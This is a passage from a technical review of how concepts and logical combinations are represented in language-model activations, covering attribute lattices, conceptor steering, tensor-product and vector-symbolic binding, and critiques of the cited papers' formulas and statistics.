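The dog and the wolf share only "canine", so the join of their concepts also contains the fox, which is neither a dog nor a wolf. Distributivity therefore fails too. The meet of the fox's concept with this join is the fox's concept, but its meet with each of the other two concepts is empty, and the join of two empty concepts is empty.

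A join is therefore a generalisation rather than an "or". That suits a program that builds a taxonomy but could be harmful in a monitor, because the join of two kinds of scam would include every text with the attributes they share, perhaps even a charity's request for donations. Xiong's main text defines the join as the union of the two regions, but the appendix gives the formula above. The two definitions differ whenever an object like the fox exists.

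Xiong proves that thresholded attribute directions always generate a complete lattice, an ordered system in which any set of concepts has a meet and a join. The proof uses the directions only to fill in a table of yes/no entries, then applies a standard theorem that holds for any such table, so random directions would also produce a lattice. The empirical question is whether the lattice read from a model's activations resembles one that people would recognise.

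### Testing the lattice on WordNet

To test this, Xiong used WordNet, a database that sorts English words into "is a" hierarchies. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used GPT-4o to propose them and label every object. Each object's vector is the average of the final-layer activations over its tokens and synonyms. Xiong found a direction for each attribute using linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups relative to their spread. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of objects with and without the attribute.

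The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the method finds). The baseline uses average vectors instead of the fitted directions.

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Attribute F1: fitted / baseline | "Is a" F1: fitted / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 / 63.7 | 77.1 / 66.7 |
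| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 / 63.3 | 70.4 / 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 / 68.1 | 75.4 / 55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 / 63.9 | 68.3 / 59.1 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 56.8 |

Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B gave similar attribute scores. The "is a" results are stronger evidence than the attribute results because they use WordNet's hierarchy, which is independent of any language model, whereas the attribute results measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels. Xiong reports that the fitted directions beat the baseline in every domain, but for "is a" relations among plants, Mistral scored 57.1 with fitted directions and 60.5 with the baseline.

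To predict that A is a B, Xiong scores how strongly A shows the attributes of B. If $\pi_A(m)$ is the average score of concept A on attribute $m$, the inclusion score is

$$\mathrm{Incl}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\, \sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \phi(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights $\phi$ should make B's own attributes count most. But Xiong rescales each list of scores to length one, so with 100 attributes a typical score is about 0.1 or −0.1. An attribute that B has then gets a weight of 0.74, and one that B lacks still gets 0.64. The inclusion of a concept in itself can't exceed 0.73, the value of $\sigma$ at 1, and typical inclusion scores lie close to 0.5. The F1 scores suggest that small differences still contain useful information, or that the code scales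 the scores differently from the published formula.

The published formulas for graded meets and joins also seem to be swapped. For each attribute, they define the meet as the smaller of the two concepts' scores and the join as the larger. Suppose Dog scores 0.9 for "pet" and Wolf scores 0.1. Taking the smaller score removes "pet" from the combined profile and leaves only shared attributes like "canine", which is what a join should do. A meet should require every attribute of both concepts, so it needs the larger score.

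In Xiong's examples, the join of "dog" and "wolf" returns the sensible generalisations "predator", "animal" and "canine", but also "pet". The meet of "eagle" and "falcon" returns "hawk" and "osprey" alongside the two original words. A hawk is neither an eagle nor a falcon, so this is not the category intersection Xiong describes. Similarly, the meet of "horse" and "zebra" returns "pony" and "stallion", neither of which is a zebra. Both meets return words for similar things, which an ordinary similarity search might also find.

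The quantitative test used 200 pairs of concepts per domain, each pair sharing at least one descendant and one ancestor in WordNet. Xiong ranked all candidates and found that the algebra placed the correct meet or join higher than averaging the vectors did. The test may be easier than it sounds, because the animal dataset has 7,473 "is a" links for 7,342 objects, so nearly every object has a single parent. In such a hierarchy, two concepts usually share a descendant only when one already falls under the other, as "dog" falls under "canine". The meet is then "dog" and the join is "canine", so both answers are already in the pair.

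### Conceptors

A conceptor keeps the idea of projecting onto a subspace but lets each direction count to a degree. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, developed it for recurrent networks, the kind that GAVEL uses as a detector. Given activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for a concept, the conceptor is the matrix $C$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - C x_i\|^2 + \alpha^{-2}\, \|C\|_F^2$$

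The first term rewards $C$ for leaving these activations unchanged, and the second penalises large entries. The solution is

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In a principal direction where the activations have a mean square of $r$, the conceptor multiplies by $r/(r + \alpha^{-2})$. With $\alpha = 1$, a direction with mean square 9 keeps 90% of its length, one with mean square 1 keeps 50%, and one with mean square 1/9 keeps 10%. The number $\alpha$ is the aperture, and raising it lets more directions through.

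Jaeger defines the connectives through the data. "Or" adds the two $R$ matrices, as if merging the datasets, and "not" inverts $R$, so that strong directions become weak and weak ones strong. "And" follows from de Morgan's law. When the inverses exist, this gives

$$\neg C = I - C, \qquad C \wedge B = (C^{-1} + B^{-1} - I)^{-1}, \qquad C \vee B = \neg(\neg C \wedge \neg B)$$

In one dimension a conceptor is just a number between 0 and 1. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, which corresponds to a mean square of 1. For $C \vee C$, the mean squares add up to 2, and the conceptor is $2/(2+1)$. For $C \wedge C$, the formula gives $1/(2 + 2 - 1)$. Since $\neg C$ is also 0.5, the contradiction $C \wedge \neg C$ has the same value:

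$$C \vee C = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad C \wedge C = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad C \wedge \neg C = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

In propositional logic, $C \vee C$ and $C \wedge C$ would both equal $C$, and $C \wedge \neg C$ would be false, or 0. Repetition changes a conceptor because "or" adds the data instead of averaging them. For a one-dimensional conceptor $C = 0.5$, joining a hundred copies by "or" gives about 0.99, although the copies add no new information. Jaeger proves that $C \vee C$ is the same as multiplying the aperture of $C$ by $\sqrt{2}$, and $C \wedge C$ is the same as dividing it by $\sqrt{2}$.

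He also proves that double negation and de Morgan's laws hold, that the order and grouping of conceptors joined by the same connective don't matter, and that the zero matrix and the identity behave as "false" and "true". Absorption, the law that A ∧ (A ∨ B) equals A, fails. If A and B are both 0.5, then A ∨ B is 2/3, and A ∧ (A ∨ B) is $1/(2 + 1.5 - 1)$, or 0.4. Distributivity fails on the same numbers, because (A ∧ A) ∨ (A ∧ B) is 1/3 ∨ 1/3, which equals 0.5 rather than 0.4.

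A conceptor whose singular values are all 0 or 1 is a projection onto a subspace, and "and", "or" and "not" become intersection, span and orthogonal complement. Repetition and absorption then hold exactly, but distributivity still fails in the example with two axes and a diagonal, contrary to Jaeger's statement that Boolean laws are preserved exactly in this case.

| Law | Subspaces | Formal concepts | Conceptors |
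|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B = B ∧ A | holds | holds | holds |
| A ∧ A = A | holds | holds | fails |
| A ∧ (A ∨ B) = A | holds | holds | fails |
| D ∧ (A ∨ B) = (D ∧ A) ∨ (D ∧ B) | fails | fails | fails |
| ¬¬A = A | holds | no general "not" | holds |
| A ∧ ¬A = false | holds | no general "not" | fails |

For "if-then", Jaeger orders conceptors by how abstract they are. Conceptor B is at least as abstract as A when $B - A$ has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently when some conceptor D satisfies A ∨ D = B. Golden Gate Bridge → Bridge would then mean that the Bridge conceptor is at least as abstract as the Golden Gate Bridge conceptor. But the ordering also depends on the aperture. If two conceptors are computed from the same activations with apertures of 1 and 2, the second counts as more abstract.

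Despite the broken laws, Jaeger used the operations to store patterns one after another in a recurrent network. He joined the conceptors of the stored patterns with "or" to find which directions were already in use, then negated the result to find the free directions. He stored the next pattern in those free directions so that it wouldn't overwrite earlier ones. This method doesn't require C ∨ C to equal C. In one demonstration, he used it to load 16 repeating patterns into a network of 100 neurons.

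### Steering with conceptors in 2024

Conceptor steering multiplies a language model's activation by a matrix, called a conceptor, whereas additive steering adds a fixed vector to the activation. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, compared the two methods on simple word tasks with GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). For each task, they wrote 100 prompts, each with several worked examples such as "hot: cold", and recorded the activation at the final colon. They then either averaged these activations into a steering vector or computed a conceptor from them. To test each method, they gave the steered model a new word without examples and checked whether the first token it produced was correct.

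Some tests also subtracted the average activation for general text, a step called mean-centring. These are the accuracies for GPT-J at the best layer and settings, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Vector | Centred vector | Conceptor | Centred conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalise | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
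| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Conceptors did better than vectors on every task. The search for settings covered 24 combinations for conceptors and 8 for vectors, but most of the gaps are too large for that difference to explain. Conceptors also need much more memory than vectors. A conceptor for activations with 4,096 entries takes 67 megabytes, so storing a thousand concepts would take 67 gigabytes at a single layer.

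Postmus and Abreu then used "and" to combine the conceptors for two tasks, and compared the result with the average of the two tasks' steering vectors. The combined conceptor was more accurate on all three pairs of tasks. For English-to-French translation with antonyms, it was also more accurate than a vector computed directly from examples of the combined task.

This is good evidence that the operation is useful, but the task requires the model to chain two functions, whereas a logical conjunction would require it to meet two conditions. The French antonym of "hot" is "froid", which satisfies neither task on its own, since the French translation of "hot" is "chaud" and its English antonym is "cold".

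Two formulas in Postmus and Abreu's paper are worth checking before implementing the algebra. The paper prints de Morgan's law as $a \wedge b = \neg(a \vee b)$ instead of $a \wedge b = \neg(\neg a \vee \neg b)$. For two conceptors of 0.9, the correct law gives 0.82 and the printed one gives 0.05. The paper's final formula for "and" is right, so this is probably a misprint. The paper also gives two formulas for "not" that agree only when the aperture is 1. At an aperture of 0.1 and a mean square of 1, $I - C$ gives the correct value of 0.99, while the formula based on the inverse of $R$ gives 0.01.

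### Sentiment, political leaning and depression

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) moved from word tasks to broader concepts: sentiment, political leaning and depression. For each, they wrote 100 pairs of contrasting sentences, such as a positive and a negative one, and computed a single conceptor from all 200 sentences. The sentiment conceptor is meant to represent sentiment in general, not positivity. A conceptor can't distinguish an activation $x$ from its opposite $-x$, because both make the same contribution to $R$.

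They steered the instruction-tuned 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 in two ways. Replacement turns the activation $z$ into $\beta C z$. Interpolation turns it into $(1-\beta)z + \beta C z$, which keeps part of the original activation. The win ratio is the share of prompts for which a classifier scores the steered answer higher on the concept than the unsteered one, so 0.5 means no effect.

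One baseline, Addition, adds the average activation of all 200 sentences. The other, DiffMean, first subtracts the average activation for random sentences. Both average over the positive and negative poles, which cancels the difference that steering vectors normally use. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did this so the baselines would steer towards the concept as a whole, but it also makes them weaker than usual.

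On 50 test prompts, conceptors reached win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers of the smaller model, against about 0.50 to 0.62 for the baselines. These are the best results from 63 settings per layer for conceptors and 4 for each baseline. If no setting had any effect and all were independent, the best of 63 would still average about 0.67 on 50 prompts, and the best of 4 about 0.57. The test on 500 new prompts is more reliable:

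| Method | Sentiment: 2B / 9B | Political leaning: 2B / 9B | Depression: 2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Addition | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.55 |
| DiffMean | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 0.02. The advantage is clear on sentiment in both models and on political leaning in the larger model. The other differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

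Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also emphasise that conceptors rarely degrade the text. They call a setting degenerate if its answers are on average more than twice as long as the unsteered ones, which usually means endless repetition. This happened in 58% of settings with Addition, 30% with DiffMean and 13% with conceptor interpolation, but in 38% with conceptor replacement. Replacement was more effective than interpolation, with a median win ratio for sentiment of 0.52 compared with 0.40. A typical interpolation setting therefore moved the text away from the concept, and users have to trade stability against effect.

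A conceptor cannot do everything a steering vector can, because multiplication can only rescale and mix what is already in the activation. No matrix $C$ satisfies $Cz = z + v$ for every $z$ unless $v$ is zero. The paper claims otherwise because the conceptor's main directions contain at least 95% of the usual difference vector for sentiment in the Gemma models, but this overlap doesn't let the conceptor add that vector. The difference matters when a user wants one pole. On prompts from the negative pole, a standard vector pointing from positive to negative reached a win ratio of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the conceptor.

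The political results fit this explanation. In a multiple-choice test, the unsteered smaller model chose the left-leaning option in 70% of questions, the right-leaning one in 22%, and a neutral one in 8%. The conceptor built from both sides eliminated the neutral choices, raised the left-leaning share to 84%, and lowered the right-leaning share. It seems to have strengthened the model's existing left lean.

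### What the Boolean combinations achieved

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested "and" and "and not", but not "or". They wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. Each question had one option that expressed both concepts, two that expressed one concept each, and one that was neutral. They measured the probability that the smaller model gave to each option, using the best setting for each method.

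The concept pairs were chosen by how much the two concepts overlap, measured as the average squared cosine between their ten main directions. Political leaning and sentiment overlap by about 0.19. Steering with "political and sentiment" raised the probability of the option that combined both concepts from 0.26 to 0.32, but it also raised the purely political option from 0.28 to 0.31, and the model didn't choose the combined option any more often.

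"Sentiment and not political" raised the probability of the sentiment-only option from 0.27 to 0.33 and lowered that of the neutral option from 0.20 to 0.12. The purely political option stayed near its original value. Since the four probabilities sum to one, the option with both must also have stayed at about 0.27. A working "not political" should have lowered both of these options. The combination made the model choose sentiment more often but did not make it avoid politics.

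Stance on abortion and stance on LGBTQ rights overlap by about 0.50. For this pair, "and" raised the option with both from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion and not LGBTQ" raised the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. This is the selective effect expected from the formula, and it is the study's best evidence for conceptor logic. The overlap is a drawback, as it is for River and Bridge, because completely removing the main LGBTQ directions would also remove about half of the squared length from the main abortion directions.

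The study doesn't compare these combinations with an additive baseline, such as adding the vector for abortion and subtracting the one for LGBTQ rights. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that the Boolean formulas cause the selective effect.

The paper's formula for "and" also can't be applied directly, because it requires inverting the conceptors. A conceptor from 200 sentences has non-zero values in at most 200 directions, while activations in this Gemma model have 2,304 dimensions, so the matrix has no inverse. Jaeger's general definition covers this case by keeping only the directions that both conceptors contain exactly. But two sets of 200 directions in 2,304 dimensions normally share no exact direction, just as two lines with a cosine of 0.99 meet only at the origin. The result would then be the zero matrix, even for very similar concepts.

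A program can avoid this by treating nearly shared directions as shared, but the result then depends on the tolerance, and the paper doesn't explain how its code handles the problem. Postmus and Abreu, who use 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions, have the same problem. "And not" is safer because the negation of a conceptor normally has non-zero values in every direction, so the combination keeps all the directions of the other concept. That may be why "and not" produced the larger effects on both pairs.

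## Representing objects, roles and order

Truth tables, half-spaces and conceptors all combine concepts without recording what each concept applies to. If detectors find Red, Blue, Square and Triangle in an image, it could show a red square and a blue triangle, or a blue square and a red triangle. Similarly, "Ann threatens Bob" and "Bob threatens Ann" activate the same concepts, although a monitor may need to identify which person to protect and which to report. The flag rules that ignored the order of the colours had a similar problem.

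The atoms lack binding, a record of which property or role belongs to which object. A researcher could add detectors for whole combinations, such as Red Square or Ann Threatens Bob. But a hundred people form 9,900 ordered pairs, and each pair would need a separate detector, with its own training examples, for every relation.

### Predicates and variables

Propositional logic treats "Ann threatens Bob" as one atom without parts. Predicate logic divides it into a relation and the individuals it connects, written Threatens(Ann, Bob). It also has variables, which stand for any individual, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). The formula ∃x (Red(x) ∧ Square(x)) is true only if the same object is both red and square.

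Variables matter most in rules. Consider

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(\text{Armed}(x) \wedge \text{Threatens}(x,y) \to \text{InDanger}(y)\big)$$

Because $x$ occurs twice, the person who is armed must also be the one who makes the threat. "Ann threatens Bob, who has a gun" doesn't meet that condition, but it makes the separate atoms Armed and Threatens true. For a fixed list of people, a program can replace the rule with one propositional copy per ordered pair. That takes 9,900 copies for a hundred people, and adding one more person adds 200.

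ActivationReasoning (Helff et al.) received the PrOntoQA rules without variables. "Each lempus is a vumpus" became lempus → vumpus, which doesn't specify who is a lempus. This works because each question concerns one individual. Suppose the problem also said that Ben is a numpus and that every numpus is fast. The program would derive ¬fast from the facts about Alex and fast from the facts about Ben, which is a contradiction even though the text is consistent.

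### Tensor products

In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced the tensor product representation, a way to store such structures in vectors, and published a longer account in 1990. The method treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as Ann and Bob, each paired with a role, such as agent (the one who acts) or patient (the one acted on). The tensor product of a filler vector $f$ and a role vector $r$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $f_i r_j$. The sum of these matrices over all pairs represents the whole structure.

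Let Ann and the agent role both be (1, 0), and let Bob and the patient role both be (0, 1). Adding the vectors for the two names gives (1, 1) for either sentence. The tensor products differ:

$$\text{Ann threatens Bob: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Bob threatens Ann: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

To find the agent, a program multiplies the matrix by the agent vector. This step, called unbinding, gives Ann's vector, (1, 0), for the first sentence and Bob's vector, (0, 1), for the second.

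Overlapping roles cause cross-talk. If the patient role were (0.6, 0.8), unbinding the agent of the first sentence would give Ann plus 0.6 times Bob. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives Ann alone, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. Such a vector exists for every role if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A space of $m$ dimensions therefore allows exact unbinding for at most $m$ roles.

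The drawback is size. A filler and a role with 1,000 entries each produce a matrix with a million entries. If the matrix for "Ann threatens Bob" then fills a role in a larger structure, such as "Carol believes that Ann threatens Bob", the result has a billion entries.

### Vector symbolic algebras

Vector symbolic algebras keep the result the same size as its parts. Tony Plate's version, from the 1990s, binds two vectors by circular convolution. With positions numbered from 0 to $d-1$,

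$$(x \circledast y)_i = \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} x_j\, y_{(i-j) \bmod d}$$

Circular convolution compresses the $d^2$ entries of the tensor product matrix into $d$ numbers by summing each wrapped diagonal. To unbind $y$, a program convolves the result with $y^{-1}$, an approximate inverse that keeps the first entry of $y$ and reverses the order of the others.

In a four-dimensional example, let Ann be (1, 1, 1, −1) and Bob be (1, 1, −1, −1). Let the agent role be (0, 1, 0, 0) and the patient role be (0, 0, 1, 0). Binding a filler to the agent role then shifts its entries one place to the right, and binding it to the patient role shifts them two places. Entries that move past the end return to the front.

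| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Bind agent and Ann | (−1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Bind patient and Bob | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Add | (−2, 0, 2, 2) |
| Unbind the agent | (0, 2, 2, −2) |
| Compare with Ann and Bob | dot products 6 and 2 |

The unbound vector matches neither Ann nor Bob exactly, because it still contains a shifted copy of Bob. The last step, clean-up, replaces it with the most similar vector from a list of known ones, here Ann. Unbinding the patient works equally well. But for "Bob threatens Ann", the sum is (0, 0, 2, 0), and unbinding the agent gives a vector with a dot product of 2 with both names. Clean-up can't choose between them, because four dimensions are too few to keep the leftover term from interfering.

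For a sum of $k$ pairs, and with an exact inverse, unbinding the first role gives

$$r_1^{-1} \circledast \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \circledast f_i \;=\; f_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} r_1^{-1} \circledast r_i \circledast f_i$$

Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, treat such leftover terms as noise for the clean-up step to remove. Each extra pair adds a leftover term. If the vectors are random and of length one, the dot product of a single leftover with a known vector is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The $k-1$ leftovers from $k$ pairs together contribute about $\sqrt{(k-1)/d}$, while the correct filler scores about 1. With 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 0.016 for two pairs, 0.16 for 101 pairs and 0.5 for 1,025 pairs. At 0.5, at least one wrong vector in a long list will probably score higher than the right one. Doubling the number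 of pairs requires about twice as many dimensions to keep the noise the same.

Roles for colour and shape don't yet solve the problem of the red square. Adding colour ⊛ red, shape ⊛ square, colour ⊛ blue and shape ⊛ triangle gives the same vector whichever colour belongs to which shape. Each object needs its own label:

$$o_1 \circledast (\text{colour} \circledast \text{red} + \text{shape} \circledast \text{square}) + o_2 \circledast (\text{colour} \circledast \text{blue} + \text{shape} \circledast \text{triangle})$$

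Circular convolution ignores order and grouping, so it can confuse nested roles. In "That Bob threatened Ann surprised Carol", Ann is the patient of a clause that is itself the agent. In "Carol heard that Ann threatened Bob", she is the agent of a clause that is the patient. Both times, her contribution to the sum is agent ⊛ patient ⊛ Ann. Using different role vectors at each level avoids the confusion.

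### Arithmetic on vectors read from Llama

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, used circular convolution to do arithmetic partway through a language model's computation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about two numbers of up to three digits, such as "What is 842 mod 910?", where "mod" means the remainder after division. They represented that question as

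$$\begin{aligned} x = {} & n_1 \circledast (\text{hundreds} \circledast 8 + \text{tens} \circledast 4 + \text{ones} \circledast 2) \\ & + n_2 \circledast (\text{hundreds} \circledast 9 + \text{tens} \circledast 1 + \text{ones} \circledast 0) + \text{type} \circledast \text{modulo} \end{aligned}$$

Unbinding $n_2$ and then "hundreds" gives a noisy version of 9. The labels $n_1$ and $n_2$ keep the digits of the two numbers apart, as $o_1$ and $o_2$ do for the shapes.

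Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained a linear encoder to compute this vector from Llama's activation at the last token of the question, just before layer 17, where the encoder made the smallest errors. A program unbinds the problem type from the vector and selects a matching Python function, which takes the digits, computes the answer and returns it as another structured vector. A linear decoder converts that vector into an activation, which the program averages with Llama's own before the model continues. The researchers first trained the decoder to reconstruct Llama's activations, then tuned it until the altered model tended to produce the right answer.

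They compared this system with Llama alone, Llama with chain-of-thought prompting, and Llama with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They trained the encoder and decoder on the first eight tasks below and kept the last two for testing. In the January 2025 version of the paper, which they later revised for a conference, they reported these percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Symbolic procedure | Llama alone | Chain-of-thought | LoRA |
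|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.0 | 57.0 | 74.0 | 18.3 |
| Multiplication (last three digits) | 97.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.4 | 62.8 | 94.0 | 89.8 |
| Least common multiple (last three digits) | 88.2 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Square, then modulo | 65.3 | 3.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
| Bitwise AND | 92.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 20.3 |
| Bitwise XOR | 97.3 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Bitwise OR | 86.9 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
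| Addition (not trained) | 99.7 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 1.0 |
| Integer division (not trained) | 98.1 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 51.0 |

The system averages 90% on the eight trained tasks, compared with 28% for chain-of-thought and 18% for LoRA. Dhanraj and Eliasmith claim in their abstract "24.50 times more problems correctly solved" than with these two methods. That figure seems to be an average of the per-task ratios, so tasks on which a baseline scored 1% dominate it. The system's average score is about 3 times that of chain-of-thought and 5 times that of LoRA.

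The baselines also look weak. LoRA lowered accuracy on modulo from 57% to 18%, although modulo was one of its training tasks. With chain-of-thought, Llama sometimes failed to finish. When asked to add 661 and 420, for example, it went on to add zeros in the quintillions place.

Python does the calculation exactly, so errors can arise only in reading the question or writing the answer back. The encoder misread 1.5% of hundreds digits, 2.0% of tens and 1.0% of ones. If these errors were independent, it would read all six digits correctly for 91% of questions. Since the system reached 97.5% on multiplication, the errors probably cluster in certain questions or tasks. Dhanraj and Eliasmith attribute the low score on "square, then modulo" partly to the difficulty of inserting the answer at a single layer.

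To protect unrelated tasks, the program leaves Llama's activation unchanged unless the problem type it reads has a dot product of at least 0.8 with a known type. One modulo question scored 1.03, while an integer division question scored at most 0.57. Performance on the two untrained tasks fell by less than one percentage point. From this, Dhanraj and Eliasmith conclude that the method doesn't harm performance on other tasks. But both tasks consist of short arithmetic questions, and the paper reports no results on ordinary text or on prompts that mention a multiplication without asking for its result.

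The Python functions are general rules with variables, since $(x \cdot y) \bmod 1000$ is defined for all whole numbers $x$ and $y$, but the variables exist only in Python. The activation supplies two numbers that are already in the question, and a short program could extract them from the text without error. The experiment shows that a linear map can recover bound digits from an activation, but doesn't test whether Llama itself applies a general rule to them.

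Recovering the digits may also depend on a fixed wording. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) tested varied question formats and numbers of up to six digits. The linear encoder averaged 53.6%, and a transformer that read the activations of several tokens averaged 93.1%. The transformer makes the system more useful, but it can do more of the binding itself, so its success is weaker evidence that Llama's activations already have this structure.

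### Role–filler structure in trained networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to use them. Smolensky is one of the co-authors. They fit vectors of the form

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to a network's activations, where training determines the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. They then replace the real activations with the fitted ones and check whether the network still gives the right output. All the main vector symbolic algebras are special cases of this formula, so a good fit doesn't reveal which of them a network resembles.

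The simplest networks reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role specified its position from both ends of the list, the fitted vectors preserved at least 99.98% of correct answers in each of ten recurrent networks. Giving every letter the same role produced a poor fit, but it worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

The main experiments use GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, Python code, and three ways of rewriting sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations for the variable part of the prompt at every layer. With the best set of roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

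They also edited single pairs. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended output 90.3% of the time. Editing only a filler's own token was usually enough to change the filler, but changing a role usually required edits to later tokens too, so the structure is spread over the sentence.

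These results could also arise if the network had a separate concept for each combination, such as "polite, describing the subject". To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when fitting the vectors. If the combinations were unrelated concepts, the fitted model would have to guess where the unfamiliar words belong, and with three such words it would be right one time in six. The fitted model did much better than this on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. However, the withheld combinations probably appeared in GPT-OSS's own training data, so the test shows that its representations are systematic, but not that it can handle new combinations. Other researchers have found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often fail when it is an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may form systematic representations only for combinations that appear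 in their training data.

The choice of roles also limits the conclusion. For GPT-OSS, the best roles came from parsers that the researchers wrote for each task. One role in the Python task is "second letter in the list that is the value of the variable x". To assign this role, the parser identifies which list belongs to $x$ before anyone builds the vector. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a successful fit can contain more information than the network's activations.

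This affects one of McCoy and colleagues' most striking results. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activation at the final full stop. It reproduced 71% of the sentences exactly from the real activations and 96% from the fitted ones. They take this gap as evidence that the network approximates a symbolic structure that the formula implements exactly. The gap could also mean that the fitted vectors include every word, while the real activations have lost some.

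The full-stop activations also fit word positions much better than grammatical roles. This complicates a rule about threats, because "Ann threatened Bob" and "Bob was threatened by Ann" have the same agent in different positions. A monitor that used only these activations would have to determine the grammatical roles itself.

The arithmetic edits are the most relevant evidence for rules with variables. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. When McCoy and colleagues replaced the 3 with an 8 in its activations, it answered −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. Later layers therefore use whichever number fills the role, as a rule with variables would. But the numbers ranged only from −9 to 9, and McCoy and colleagues studied the representations rather than the circuits that compute with them.

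### Separating the rules themselves

A network might also represent the rule of inference it is applying. Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, trained networks to represent such rules separately. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses its input into a short vector with some random variation, then uses a decoder to produce text from that vector. Their vector has 32 entries, and their decoder is Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small language model. The rules are seven mathematical operations (such as differentiation), 24 valid forms of syllogism, and ten types of inference in explanations.

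In their 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues added a classifier to identify the rule from the vector. When they gave the classifier's errors a high weight in training, the vectors formed a distinct cluster for each rule, and examples of different rules changed the encoder's weights in nearly perpendicular directions. With a tenth of that weight, the clusters disappeared. The MLP layers separated the rules better than the attention layers did. But the input includes the name of the rule, so a cluster for differentiation may reflect little more than the word "differentiation".

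Better separation didn't consistently improve reasoning. The most accurate versions added the vector to the attention block's queries, which help determine how much weight each earlier token gets. This raised accuracy on mathematics from 38% for Qwen alone to 51% with a high classifier weight and 66% with half that weight. On syllogisms, the high classifier weight lowered accuracy from 70% for Qwen alone to 33%. The best syllogism result, 92%, came from a version without the part of the network that predicts the rule.

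The mathematics problems also directly test the use of variables. When Zhang and colleagues used different letters in the expressions, accuracy fell from 66% to 1.9%, the same as for Qwen alone. A system that had learned differentiation as a general rule would be unaffected, because the derivative of 8 sin u is 8 cos u whatever letter replaces u. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their system has learned such a rule. They define a rule as a memorised pattern of inputs and outputs, and leave generalisation to future work.

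## Logical formulas as explanations of neurons

Someone writing a rule for a monitor starts with concepts and then needs detectors for them. Researchers can also start with a neuron whose role is unknown and search for the logical formula that best describes when it is active. Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced this search in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* as an extension of Network Dissection, an earlier method that labels each neuron with the single concept that fits it best.

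### Scoring a formula

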